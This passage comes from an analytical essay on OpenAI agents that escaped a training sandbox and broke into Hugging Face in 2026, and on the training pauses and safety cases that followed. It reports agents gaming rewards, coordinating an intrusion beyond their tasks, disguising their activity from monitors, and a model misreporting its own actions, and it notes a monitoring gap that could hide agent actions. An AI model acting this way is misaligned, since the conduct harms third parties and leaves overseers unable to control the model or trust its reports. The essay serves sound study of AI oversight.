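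How to prevent another attack depends on which account is right. Keeping the solutions off the internet would remove much of the incentive if the agents broke in to get answers, but would make little difference if they broke in to learn how the scorer worked. Both accounts could be partly right, since hundreds of agents took part and may have had different aims.

METR had good reason to write "seemed". The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it was doing, although only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reached its graders and monitors. Even when a model's written reasoning is unaltered, it is imperfect evidence of the model's motive.

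OpenAI also chose the dates that METR could investigate, excluded the earlier incidents in training, and could remove non-public information from the published findings. METR said the report disclosed any removal that was important to its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

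### How far training explains the attack

To find the cause, OpenAI examined how it had trained the models. It had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and scored well, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training runs that contributed to the research model mainly responsible for the attack.

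The company had also trained its models to keep trying and to work with other agents, and it believes both habits carried over to the message board. ExploitGym gave the models many chances to do both, because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

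This explanation is plausible and suggests what to change in training, but it is weaker than the explanation of GPT-4o's misbehaviour, which researchers tested by altering a feature inside the model. OpenAI's report does not describe retraining the model without the misplaced rewards to see whether it would still attack other systems. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The instructions and software are a useful safeguard, but this result doesn't explain why the models behaved as they did without them.

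It is also unclear why about 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack. Some of those that did join recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task, and nobody has identified what inside the model led them to go ahead anyway. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into both the motives behind serious incidents and how training had produced them. METR's own investigation could address only the motives, because the incidents in training were outside its scope.

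### Who had to answer for it

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were behind the break-in. This settled which organisation had to answer for it. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That admission concerns its conduct and does not establish its legal liability. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability.

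It is harder to say which people at OpenAI were responsible. One group saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in May, and another let the test continue in June. In early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp how important the message board was. As in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of programmers and commanders, enough people knew enough to prevent the harm, but perhaps no one had both the knowledge and the authority to do so.

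Matthias's responsibility gap does not fit this case well. OpenAI's staff had already seen agents escape to the internet and take over an internal system, so they could have foreseen that agents might break into something else, even if nobody there could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

### Why many agents are harder to trace than one

An agent's behaviour may make no sense to an investigator who reads only that agent's transcript. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. One agent coordinated much of the work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with this coordinator, often through other agents. Agents also used login details that others had found and posted, so tracing the cause of one agent's action might require the records of several others.

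Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that checking each component separately cannot reveal harm of this kind, because the harm comes from how the components interact. They want developers to keep provenance, a continuous record of which agents, tools and people contributed to an outcome. It should allow someone to estimate the causal contribution of a party p, such as a developer, to a harm ω:

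κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ].

Here τ is the sequence of events that led to the harm, and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence without p's relevant decisions. If a harm were 90% likely with a developer's decisions and 20% likely without them, the developer's contribution would be 0.7.

The same measure shows why a break-in by many agents is hard to trace to any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 700 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a way into a company's systems. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. Removing any one agent lowers that chance by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so each agent seems to have contributed almost nothing.

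If one company runs all 700 agents, investigators can avoid this problem by treating them as a single group. Without that company's decisions, the chance of a break-in falls to zero, so the company's contribution is 99.9 percentage points. But if seven companies ran 100 agents each, removing any one company would lower the chance by only about 0.15 points. Each company could truthfully say that the break-in would almost certainly have happened without it.

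Hu and colleagues also ask what each party could reasonably have foreseen, and would assign any remaining responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example by setting standards or monitoring. They describe κ as a theoretical guide that investigators would have to approximate, partly by replaying events with something removed. That would be difficult with agents that exchange messages, because removing one could change what hundreds of others did afterwards. At Hugging Face, the records were good enough to identify the company that ran every agent involved. If agents from several companies carried out a break-in, even the identities of those companies could be in doubt.

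### Two pauses and a cancelled release

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had already suspended access to a model because of its behaviour. The model was built for long tasks, and during limited internal use staff saw failures that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI restored access for some users after adding new tests, training the model further and monitoring it more closely, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

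The pauses after the break-in were larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the models would behave as intended. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

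The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, probably a misprint for 20 September. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), published on 26 September, also places the escape on the previous weekend.

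OpenAI's monitoring detected the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the automatic shutdown system failed, and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert, as Forkast reported in *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The rules OpenAI had described in August required staff to pause a run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

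In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models involved in the escape. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to go beyond its task without asking permission, even when that might be unsafe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her account in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI did not need to know why the model had got worse before refusing to release it, because bad behaviour in a test is a good reason to withhold permission whatever its cause.

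### What OpenAI required before resuming

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. It had cut off frontier training from the live internet and used teams of its own agents to look for ways out of the new environment. The agents found flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting training.

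In these accounts, OpenAI did not have to explain why the model had tried to reach the internet before training could resume. OpenAI had studied the causes of the July attack and was changing its training as a result, but it allowed training to resume because it had made escape harder and detection more likely. To detect unwanted behaviour, its monitoring also searches the models' internal activity for patterns associated with it, and this can raise an alarm without anyone knowing what produced the pattern.

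Boeing won permission for the 787 on similar grounds by putting its battery in a steel enclosure, but a battery does not search its enclosure for weak points. After the July break-in, OpenAI closed the routes that the agents had used, and in September a model found another. If its models keep looking for ways out after each repair, OpenAI has to find every important flaw before they do. Understanding why they look might help the company remove the cause, though it would still need the sandbox until it had confirmed that the change worked.

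OpenAI reported that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times noted that the two organisations had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

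### Safety cases for training

In September OpenAI also described how developers could make a safety case for training a new model. A frontier training run would continue only if someone had first argued that it was acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed extending them to development, including training. The July attack supports that extension, since the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

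OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced its own safety cases by November. The company divides a model's progress into research, use by employees and release to customers, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. It gives more weight to the model's own behaviour once people start using the model for practical work.

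A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the run within minutes. Each claim would need evidence, such as attempted escapes by other agents or a timed shutdown, and a reviewer could reject the case if any claim lacked it. A realistic shutdown drill might have revealed the fault that left the September run going for two and a half hours.

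Such a case might also have prevented the July break-in. Anyone arguing that the ExploitGym agents could not reach the internet would have had to account for the other agents that had reached it in May. OpenAI had this information, but nobody was required to gather it in one place and defend a decision to continue. A case would have helped in this way only if whoever wrote it had learned about earlier incidents, which would not have been certain at OpenAI that summer.

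Critics can object that the developer is judging itself. OpenAI's staff write the case, its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process. All of them belong to an organisation that loses time and money when training stops. In a September policy statement, OpenAI promised to slow or stop development when continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but the company decides what is unacceptable. It sometimes decides against its commercial interest, as it did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but that isn't evidence that it would do so when a rival was about to overtake it. An outside reviewer would help if it could choose what to examine, which METR could not do in July. Even then, the reviewer could be wrong, as the FAA was when it accepted Boeing's mistaken assumption about the 787's battery.

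The other main objection is that containment had already failed twice when OpenAI made its proposal. The company can reply that it no longer relies on containment alone. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through its newer monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even with a delay like September's, staff would have had over 27 hours to stop them. However, the test favours the new system, because OpenAI built it after learning what the agents had done, and a future model may try something else or move faster.

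Mowshowitz doubted that safety cases would be enough, but thought that using them fully would be far better than existing practice. Their value depends largely on how well a developer can test the sandbox before training. OpenAI tests its sandboxes with its strongest existing models, but a frontier training run is meant to produce a stronger one. A safety case based on those tests becomes less reliable as the new model improves, so it would also have to specify when the developer must pause training and retest the sandbox with that model.
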